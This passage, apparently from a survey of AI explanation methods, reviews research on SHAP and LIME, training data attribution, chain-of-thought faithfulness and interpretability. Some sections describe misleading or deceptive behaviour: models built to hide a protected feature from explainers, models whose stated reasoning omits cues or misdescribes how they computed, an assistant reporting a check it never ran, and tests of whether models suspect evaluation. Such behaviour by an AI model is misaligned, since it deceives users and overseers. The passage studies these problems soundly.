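No rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than tossing a coin, which gives ½ + ½ = 1. The proof constructs a model like B for every model like A. For any behaviour near the person and any score, there is a model with that behaviour and that score.

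This result concerns guarantees and doesn't imply that SHAP values are usually wrong. Real training might rarely produce curves like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages over a family of very simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. They prove that under certain conditions the sign of the score disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether the scores could predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. To get the correct answers, they moved the feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and watched the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input)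 sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. The image result matters less, because each feature was a single pixel, and few people use a heat map to predict the effect of making one pixel slightly brighter.

The theorem doesn't cover linear models, for which most methods give the right answer, or plain gradients, which the paper proves are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Anyone with access to the model can also run it again with different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to find out whether a feature matters, assuming the output can't change faster than the feature does. When one feature moves by up to 5%, five runs at random values detect a 1% change in the output at least 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly with more features, and the paper's figure for ten at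 once is about 20,000. Dana's bank needs one run to tell her what a 3,000-dollar raise would do.

Summaries sometimes make the theorem broader than it is. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. But the theorem isn't about disagreement. In the example above, all complete and linear methods give −10 for both A and B, and this doesn't help Dana.

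### Explanations that hide a feature

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could exploit the unrealistic inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on. Their models use a protected characteristic, such as race, to decide real cases, but switch to a harmless feature when an input looks artificial. Because the explanation methods mostly test artificial inputs, they attribute the model's decisions to the harmless feature. The scores may be correct for the altered inputs but wrong for the real cases.

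Measures of faithfulness don't necessarily catch this. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt the attack on three datasets from lending and criminal justice, which gave them ten manipulated models. For each model, they used two common measures to compare a correct explanation, which named the protected characteristic, with false ones that named a harmless feature. The first measure changes the features that an explanation calls important and gives a better score if the output changes a lot. It failed to score the correct explanation higher for three of the ten models. The second changes the features called unimportant and gives a better score if the output changes little. It failed for seven. Both measures rely on altered inputs, so the attack that misleads the explanation method can also distort their scores.

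Those counts may even overstate success, because they compare the protected characteristic only with the harmless features that the attack used as decoys. For one model counted as a success, the characteristic that decided every case scored 0.006 on the first measure, while the remaining features averaged 0.067.

Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE that uses only real records. It finds the people whose values for the feature cited in an explanation are closest to the applicant's, then checks whether the model's outputs for those people predict its output for the applicant. For all ten models, the correct explanation scored higher on AXE, with at least 0.95 for the protected characteristic and at most 0.77 for the decoys.

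This works well when the protected characteristic is the best predictor of the decision, as it was here. But AXE can't distinguish a feature the model uses from an unused perfect copy. In the earlier example where district and ethnic group coincide, explanations naming either one would get the same score. AXE therefore has the strengths and weaknesses of the conditional value function.

The attack matters most when the organisation explaining a decision also has an interest in how that decision looks. A bank chooses its model, attribution method and baseline, and can also choose the measure of faithfulness. If it publishes a chart in which ethnicity has a SHAP value near zero, the chart is weak evidence that ethnicity played no part, even if the faithfulness score is good. The two simpler checks suggested earlier, comparing decisions across groups and reading an accurate list of inputs, would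 each expose these particular models.

Explanations can also make a model look fairer than it is without anyone intending it. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied methods that explain a complex model by fitting a simple one to its predictions. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the simple model approves 55% and 50%. Anyone who judged the bank by the simple model would see a gap of 5 points instead of 20, because the simple model's errors lower the rate for men by 5 points and raise it for women by 10.

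In tests on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice, the simple models matched the original model's predictions less well for some groups than for others. The gap was as large as 7%, and for disadvantaged groups the match was up to 21% below the overall average. Weighting groups more equally when fitting the simple models reduced the gaps but didn't remove them. An average faithfulness score can therefore overstate how faithful the explanations are for the people most likely to need them.

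### Known answers and narrower claims

Researchers can respond to these problems by testing methods on cases where they already know the right answer, but it is difficult to decide what counts as the right answer. Some benchmarks use the coefficients of a linear model. Rawal and colleagues criticise this because the coefficients are the same for every person. In the bank's formula, inquiries have the largest coefficient, at ten points each, but debt contributes most to Dana's score because her debt payments are far above average. Her correct explanation would be scored as wrong on a benchmark that ranked the raw coefficients.

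Other benchmarks use artificial data in which researchers decide which features are related to the outcome. Many attribution methods fail these benchmarks because they assign importance to suppressor variables, which only help the model cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues list *pixel flipping*, a removal test for evaluating explanations, among the procedures that also assign importance to suppressors. Assigning importance to a suppressor can therefore make a method pass a removal test but fail a test on artificial data.

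Another response is to claim less. "Income accounts for 10 of the 60 points between Dana and the average applicant" is true under both curve A and curve B. The mistake is to infer from this that a small raise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a similar inference in a study of cancer trials, in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem assumes features that vary continuously, so it doesn't cover criteria that are either on or off, but the inference is still unsafe because opposite effects can cancel. The researchers could have checked by removing each criterion and recalculating the result.

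### A model trained to support its attributions

Developers can also build a model so that its explanations are faithful by design. An ambitious recent attempt is Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model trained to fill in masked tokens. Madsen and colleagues score its inputs with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. When they later trained the model to follow instructions, they kept masking the user's text as well as the reply, so that a question with masked words would still resemble the training data.

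Training a model with masked tokens makes it reasonable to ask what the model would do without a given word, but it doesn't guarantee that the attribution scores give the right answer. Madsen and colleagues define a token's importance as the drop in the output when the mask replaces it, which is occlusion. Integrated Gradients can give different scores if the output's slope changes between the mask and the token, or if tokens interact. The paper describes the points between the mask and the token as states that the model was trained on, but training replaces whole tokens, so the model is never trained on an input halfway between a word and a mask. Replacing tokens one at a time and comparing the results with the scores would show how much this matters.

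The paper's four measures of interpretability don't include such a test. They all concern another part of the design, a layer of more than 33,000 labelled "concepts" plus a larger number of unlabelled ones that the model works out for itself. They measure:

- how accurately the layer detects labelled concepts in a text;
- how well the labelled and unlabelled parts avoid carrying the same information;
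- how much of the output comes through the layer, which was 88% before instruction training;
- whether the words a concept promotes fit its label, which another language model rated at 3.77 out of 5 on average.

The developers built the model so that the contributions of the concepts and a remainder add up exactly to the score for each output token. But the 88% includes the unlabelled concepts, so it isn't the share that a person could read in words. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the remainder, which would have raised the figure to 100%, but they kept it because removing it weakened the model's abilities too much.

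They describe the result as competitive with similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The averages for the other models in the table below are simple means of the paper's figures.

| Version | Steerling-8B | Other models | Average of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 48.2 to 67.3 | 57.8 |
| After instruction training, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 27.9 to 55.4 | 45.4 |

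Steerling-8B is about 11% below the average before instruction training and 26% below it afterwards. Some of the gap comes from choices that have little to do with interpretability, such as training data with little mathematics or code. Masking too many tokens can also lower performance. In two short runs from the same checkpoint, the model scored 42% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when the share of masked tokens varied evenly, but 28% when it was usually around 80%.

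The concept layer itself seems to reduce performance by less than the gap in the table. It contains only 4% of the model's parameters, and adding it to a series of smaller models had only a small effect on how quickly performance improved with more computation. But Madsen and colleagues didn't train a second model of the same size without the layer, so the gap combines the effect of making the model interpretable with the effects of less computation and different data.

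## Does training data attribution find the data that mattered?

Anyone who can run a model can check a claim about its inputs by changing an input and running the model again. Checking a claim about training data requires *counterfactual retraining*, which means training the model again without chosen examples to see what difference they made. This usually takes too much compute for a large language model, so researchers also use tests that need less, and these don't all measure the same thing.

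### Four ways to test the scores

The most direct test, leave-one-out retraining, is to delete examples one at a time, retrain the model, and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. Training involves chance, so measuring the effect of each deletion takes several runs. The test also misses the effects of groups of examples. If a model learned a fact only from two duplicate documents, deleting just one may barely change the model, so a method that scores both at zero can pass.

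The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests groups. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, call it a standard metric. It works like this:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train several models on each subset and average their outputs for the query.
3. Predict each average by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
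4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and correlate the two rankings.

In the earlier example, a model estimates the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and every influence estimate is a fifth too small. The LDS is still a perfect 1, because it depends only on the order of the predictions, and adding up the estimates ranks all ten subsets of three numbers correctly.

Adding up scores also misses joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with two pairs of document groups, in which a model succeeds only if it was trained on at least one group from each pair. There are six ways to choose two groups, and the model succeeds with four of them and fails with two. But the groups are interchangeable and get equal scores, so the summed scores predict the same result for all six.

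Random subsets are also a poor test for repeated facts. If ten documents state a fact and any one of them is enough to teach it, about 99.9% of random halves of the data still contain at least one of the ten. The LDS would hardly depend on whether the method had found them.

Chance in training lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. Vary and colleagues measure this effect with λ, the variance between runs on the same data divided by the variance between subsets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, λ was 3.43, so chance moved the output more than the choice of data did. On two language datasets it was 0.19 and 0.39. With R runs per subset, the measured correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). With five runs per subset, a perfect method would get only 0.77 on CIFAR-10, but 0.98 on the language dataset where λ is 0.19. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating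 λ from as few as two runs, which reproduces the usual five-run result with two to five times fewer retrainings.

Tests of this kind still take a lot of computation. They typically require hundreds or even thousands of retrainings, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025). In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider the LDS infeasible for all but smaller language models.

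Chang and colleagues use a *tail-patch test*, which needs no retraining. They train the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measure how much more probable an answer becomes. This shows what the passage would add at the end of training, which can differ from what it contributed earlier. For example, another step may change very little if the model has already learned everything it can from the passage. But the test works at a scale the other tests can't reach. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used it on a model with 70 billion parameters, for which they had scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

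Researchers can also check whether a method finds documents they already believe are relevant. *Recall* is the share of those documents that appear near the top of the ranking, and *precision* is the share of the top results that are among those documents. Both are quick to calculate, but researchers who use them are assuming that these documents are the ones the model learned from.

### Scores for the wrong optimiser

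Deng and colleagues measured how much accuracy an attribution method loses if it assumes plain gradient descent for a model trained with AdamW. They retrained models with one example skipped at one step, then correlated the resulting changes with the scores from the gradient descent formula and from their own AdamW formula.

| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
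| Small image network | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right formula roughly doubles the correlation for the two language models. But at Llama's higher learning rate, the correlation is still only 0.276, which is too weak to support a claim about any particular example. These figures also measure only the effect of skipping an example once, which is not the same as the effect of never training on it.

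Deng and colleagues derive a way to estimate the error in each example's attribution score without retraining. The estimates correlated with the actual errors at 0.83 to 0.89, so a developer could publish them beside the scores.

### Stating a fact and influencing the model

Most tests on language models concern facts, because people can identify the documents that state them. Chang and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model 5,415 prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". For each prompt, they searched all 365 million training passages with TrackStar, with the word-matching formula BM25, and with Gecko, which uses a separate model to compare the meaning of texts. *Mean reciprocal rank* is 1 if a passage that states the fact always comes first, and ½ if it always comes second.

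| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch: rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but one more training step on TrackStar's passages had about 2.5 times the effect of a step on BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the probability of the fact by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages that state a fact are not necessarily the ones that influence the model most.

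Some of their examples make this plausible. The model correctly completed a prompt about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa". The top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu, so the answer may have been a guess based on the name. For a prompt about another man's native language, the top passage included only his birthplace, Amsterdam. Other results look like plain errors, such as an announcement for a comedy podcast that ranked top for a prompt about the city where Cadillac began.

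But the tail-patch test probably favours TrackStar. A single training step on a passage changes the loss on an answer roughly in proportion to the similarity between their gradients, and TrackStar ranks passages by a version of that similarity. The result is good evidence that passages stating a fact add little at the end of training, but weaker evidence about what they taught the model earlier. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be narrower for today's largest models.

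Text search finds statements of a fact well because most of these facts connect two names. A passage that states the fact usually contains both, and names are often rare words, which BM25 weights heavily. An influence method has to recover the same connection from gradients that also reflect the passage's length, style and every other topic in it. The number of passages also matters. TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues tested it with 300 wrong sentences per fact, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million passages.

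Jiao and colleagues paraphrased documents to remove this advantage in the fact-tracing part of their benchmark. No method was consistently best across all the benchmark's tasks, and simple alternatives sometimes matched or beat attribution. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. Performance fell substantially when the harmless examples included refusals of similar unsafe requests, and a developer would want to keep those refusals.

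### Retraining without the fact

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, established which sentences mattered before they tested any attribution scores. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong. For those questions, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among the ones they had removed.

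Precision reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, it was at most 35% in a general collection of texts and 26% in Wikipedia. BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, since searching for "himself" is enough to find them.

Many of the misses were still relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". But the method also had help that ordinary users lack, because somebody had to supply both the right answer and a wrong one. It ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on the two. The right answer alone was not enough for reflexives or for words such as "anymore" that need a negative.

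For facts, the top ten sentences often mentioned only one of the two names, for example Paris without France. In Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one and 19% mentioned both.

Removing the sentences about a fact also had a surprisingly small effect on overall accuracy:

| | General collection | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Accuracy with all the data | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after removal | 15.1% | 17.3% |
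| Facts the full model knew (calculated) | about 113 | about 660 |
| Of those, facts the reduced model lost | 52 | 261 |

The fall of 3 to 4 points understates how many facts the reduced models lost, because they also gained some. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that removing mentions of Warsaw can make "Prague" the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. In the general collection, the reduced model lost nearly half of the facts the full model had learned. Some of the losses and gains are probably due to chance, since each version was trained only once.

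The models still got more than half of the known facts right, although the researchers had removed every sentence they could find that named both things in a fact, and sentences that named only one if that name was fairly rare. The filter will have missed some sentences that used other names. The models could also choose the right answer from about 32 options by using related facts or favoring common answers.

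The facts that the reduced model retained have no "source" in the sense of a sentence whose removal would have changed the model's answer. Documentation that names a source for one of these facts describes where a reader can find it, which may have little to do with how the model came to produce it. The removed sentences did matter as a set for the facts that the reduced model lost, but the experiment doesn't show that any one of them was necessary.

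### Invented facts

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on made-up functions that always return the same value, and on made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. Because the functions and rules were invented, the model could only have learned them from the fine-tuning data. The researchers could then change one property of the training set at a time.

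TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document about each of 50 functions to below 0.1 with 50 documents about each. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. A random ranking would get 0.02 in both cases, so the relevant documents had not become harder to find by chance. When the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero. BM25, which matches keywords, did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names.

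Removing one of 50 documents about a function should have little effect, so a small score for each would be correct. But all 50 should rank above documents about other functions. Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to two details of how methods calculate scores.

One is the loss. The usual loss on a token that the model predicts with probability p is −ln p. Its gradient is related to that of another loss, the *negative log-odds*:

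gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln(p/(1 − p))

The factor 1 − p is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the token that states a fact counts less the better the model has learned it. Using the log-odds gradient removes this factor.

Averaging token scores over a whole document can also rank an irrelevant document above a relevant one. If ten tokens in a relevant 100-token document score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1, and an irrelevant document in which every token scores 0.2 ranks higher. If the method averages only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the scores are 1 and 0.2, and the relevant document ranks first.

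In the version with 50 documents per function and misleading wording, the plain gradient dot product had these results:

| | All tokens | Ten best tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across all the invented tasks, making both changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

Higher recall could mean only that the methods had become better at finding related text, so Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents from a collection of real facts and retrained. Accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the log-odds version. For EK-FAC, the two changes increased the fall from 30% to 46%. This is much stronger evidence than recall that the revised scores identify data that mattered. However, keeping only the best tokens made little difference here, and a developer has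 no obvious way to choose how many to keep when the right answer is unknown. The answers in the invented tasks were single tokens, so the gains may not extend to whole paragraphs.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues traced a small model's toxic output to its training text. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest attribution scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Penalising small clusters of high-scoring tokens during training reduced it by a factor of four to ten, so whole documents seem to have been too coarse a unit.

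### Deleting examples and rewriting them

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed relatively poorly across various tasks. The scores might identify the wrong examples, or they might identify the right ones but deleting those examples might have little effect. To distinguish these explanations, Luo, Wang and colleagues made different changes to the same fine-tuning examples in four open models in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026).

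The experiments mainly measured whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. An influence function was used to select the 2.5% of training examples predicted to strengthen this behavior most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers changed the behavior strongly in either direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

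A test of how well a 7-billion-parameter model refuses harmful requests had a similar result. "Helpful" examples here are those that the scores predicted would strengthen refusal, and higher numbers mean a safer model.

| Change to the training data | HarmBench | WJB-Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.792 |
| Delete the helpful examples | 0.825 | 0.784 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.779 |
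| Rewrite their answers to refuse | 0.859 | 0.880 |
| Rewrite their answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.334 |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | 0.631 | 0.346 |

The influence function's formula predicts that deleting the helpful examples and doubling their weight will have opposite effects, but both made the model slightly less safe. The examples it selected were still good places to intervene, at least for HarmBench. On WJB-Harmful, teaching the model to comply worked almost as well with random examples as with the selected ones.

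Rewriting answers as refusals also made the model worse at handling harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Its score on a test of such requests fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues stress that rewriting an example changes what it teaches, so the success of rewriting doesn't confirm the predicted effect of removing the example.

### Twelve methods, different sources

A reader might trust attribution methods more if several of them picked the same documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, text similarity measured by a separate model, or shared words.

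One measure of agreement between attribution methods is how often the scores from one method correctly predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method was based on shared words and the other on text similarity.

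Methods based on shared words and methods based on gradients measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. But the choice of method can determine who appears to be responsible for an output. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. For example, a company facing a copyright claim could report only the results of a gradient method that ranks the claimant's articles low.

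### Sources, credit and blame

Matlin and colleagues distinguish *contributive attribution*, which concerns how data shaped a model, from *corroborative attribution*, which finds sources that support an output. They also point out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data are different experiments, so an estimate for one doesn't justify a claim about another. A model document could keep its claims apart like this:

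| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The training data contained this document | A match in the data itself |
| This document supports the model's answer | A person or another model reads it and confirms that it does |
| The model gave this answer because of these documents | Retraining without all of them, over several runs |
| Removing these documents would make the next model safer | A trial of that removal, including its effects on other behaviour |

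An influence score alone establishes none of these. A developer can honestly publish the score as an estimate, along with the method's name and the method's results on a test like the ones above, or use it to choose which documents to remove in a retraining experiment.

Before using attribution scores to pay people for their data, a developer has to decide which kind of contribution deserves payment. Suppose ten publishers state the same lending rule and any one of them would have been enough to teach it to a model. Leave-one-out scores are zero for all ten, so nobody gets paid, while Shapley values give each publisher a tenth of the credit. Neither calculation is mistaken, because they measure different kinds of contribution. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in the scores could also lead to unfair compensation, unwarranted blame or the removal of useful data. Matlin and colleagues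 note that even an accurate score doesn't settle whether the developer was allowed to use the data.

It is easier to tell which training data caused a result when retraining is practical. If the bank suspects that a few hundred loans from one broker caused the ten-point penalty for each inquiry, it can refit the formula without those loans and publish both penalties. A language-model developer could do the same for a batch of fine-tuning data, but could rarely do it for a single web page.

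## Can a language model's own account, or a reading of its internals, be relied on?

Suppose the bank's assistant spends an hour on Dana's file, reading documents and calling other programs, and then reports a check that it never ran. To score the inputs, the developer would have to run the model many times with parts of a very long record missing. The scores would only rank pieces of text, and the developer may want to know something else, such as whether the model internally represented its report as false. For questions like this, system cards also use *self-explanations*, which are the model's own accounts in words of why it gave an answer, and readings of the model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce.

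Often nobody can check these explanations directly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use readings of activations to judge whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. The cards are mostly tentative about how far to trust the result. Researchers therefore try the methods on easier questions whose answers they can find another way.

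### Planting a cue

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. To test whether those steps include what decided the answer, a researcher adds a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and compares the model's answers with and without it.

*CRoS* (2026) describes a strict version. It starts with questions that the model gets right, adds cues that suggest wrong answers, and counts only the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the cue's influence. If the model switches on 40 of 200 questions and its chain of thought acknowledges the cue's influence in 10 of those cases, it scores 25%. The other 160 are excluded because there was no influence to acknowledge.

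The best-known results are now old. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. This made GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 more likely to choose that letter. When the pattern favoured wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

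Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate how unfaithful models are. A chain of thought that omits a cue may still describe the other steps correctly. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. A model needs no reasoning to copy a suggested answer, so cue tests probably focus on cases where the written steps matter least. They are weaker evidence about whether the written steps are faithful in a long calculation that the model couldn't do without writing it out.

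### Training a model to name what it used

A model can also make the opposite mistake and credit information that didn't affect its answer. Suppose a loan officer asks the assistant whether a payslip meets the bank's policy, and adds that she thinks it doesn't. If the assistant agrees, she needs to know whether it would have given the same answer without her opinion, because otherwise she may be counting that opinion twice.

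In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test for both errors. They give a model a question with a suggested answer and ask it to end its reply with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". Then they ask the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model originally gave the suggested answer but gives it at most once in the reruns, they count the suggestion as influential. If it gives that answer three or four times, or originally rejected the suggestion, they count the suggestion as not influential. They leave out cases where the model gives the suggested answer in two of the reruns.

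The score is the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions named + share of non-influential suggestions not named)

A model that always writes "none" scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, the same as guessing. The table shows some of the results on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions.

| Model | Influential suggestions named | Non-influential suggestions named | Balanced accuracy |
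|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, before and after training | 6%, then 68% | 1%, then 10% | 0.53, then 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, before and after training | 56%, then 74% | 19%, then 12% | 0.69, then 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, before and after training | 22%, then 75% | 15%, then 15% | 0.53, then 0.80 |

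All eleven frontier models in the study scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Suggestions rarely sway frontier models, and Claude Opus 5.5's 10% comes from only 126 cases in which a suggestion did, so it doesn't mean that the model conceals an influence in 90% of all its answers. In those cases, however, the user would usually not learn of the influence from the answer.

The training method, called CREDIT, uses the reruns to make its own answer key:

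1. The model answers a question that comes with a suggestion, a retrieved passage, a search result or another AI's answer, and writes its line about what it relied on.
2. Four reruns without that information establish whether it was influential.
3. A program keeps the reasoning and the answer but replaces the line with a correct one. For an influential suggestion, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it".
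4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the corrected responses.

The method needs no human labels. On a smaller test set of 105 questions, it raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The frontier models received instructions but not this training, so the comparison shows how training can help and doesn't show that small models understand themselves better.

Even the gains on the large set partly reflect an easy pattern. Models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them, so a rule that names the suggestion as an influence whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76–0.89 without consulting the model. Among matching answers, where this rule can only score 0.5, training raised the scores of the three models in the table from 0.52–0.61 to 0.69–0.75. These scores are the relevant ones for the loan officer, because she can already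 see that the assistant agrees with her.

Two comparisons on the small test set suggest that the corrected lines themselves cause the improvement. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the lines among the training examples, Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50. When they instead trained it to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but still 0.50 in the final answer. A developer therefore cannot establish that a model's answers are candid by showing only that its chain of thought is.

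The skill also depends on what the training covers. Qwen3-8B's score barely rose, from 0.62 to 0.63, for answers hidden in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Training only on users' suggestions lowered its score for crediting search results from 0.72 to 0.53. Like a low score in context attribution, "none" means only that removing the information would probably not have changed the answer.

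A model trained to predict its own behaviour might learn to report on its own workings, or it might learn to predict as an outsider would. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training two models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own responses. They also trained each model on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that a model had special access to its own reasons.

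### Features inside the network

An activation can be a list of thousands of numbers, and a single position in the list usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with nearly all of the a's equal to zero

The directions d are called *SAE features*. They are internal to the model, whereas Dana's income is a feature of the input. For a question about Dallas, one active direction might correspond to Texas and another to cities. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few directions, whether or not those directions mean anything to a person. A person or another model later labels each feature based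 on the texts that activate it most. A label can accurately predict when a feature is active and still fail to describe what the feature does.

Reading the features also takes a lot of work. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

An *attribution graph* links such features into a path from the input to the output and estimates how much each one contributed to the next. Šekrst and Geld describe a graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku after asking it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through a "Texas" feature to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intervention matters because it changed the original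 model's answer, whereas the graph describes a substitute network trained to imitate that model with readable parts. A graph can also contradict a model's explanation of itself. Barez and colleagues recount that a graph showed the model adding 36 and 59 by combining a calculation with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

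Each graph takes a lot of human work, so it would help if a standard attribution method could pick out the features that matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters:

1. They trained two small classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the model's SAE features.
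2. They used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to a classifier's output.
3. They turned up each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

The size of the SHAP score correlated with the size of this change at 0.256 for the linear classifier and 0.279 for the small neural network. The two did not agree significantly on direction, meaning whether a feature pushed the model towards the positive or the negative word. For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with each other much better, at 0.42 to 0.80. This is another reason not to treat agreement between methods as evidence of faithfulness.

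SHAP may not be the only cause of the failure. The scores explained the classifiers, which could rely on different features from GPT-2 itself. They were also averaged over many reviews, so a feature's positive and negative contributions could cancel out. The linear classifier's weights, which aren't averaged this way, did correlate with direction, at 0.41. SHAP scores for individual reviews also did better on direction than the averages, though still poorly. The test covered one small model and one simple task, so it is weak evidence of how well the same scores would work on a current model.

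### Turning an activation into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary of directions with ordinary English. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives one activation h, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a short description of it.
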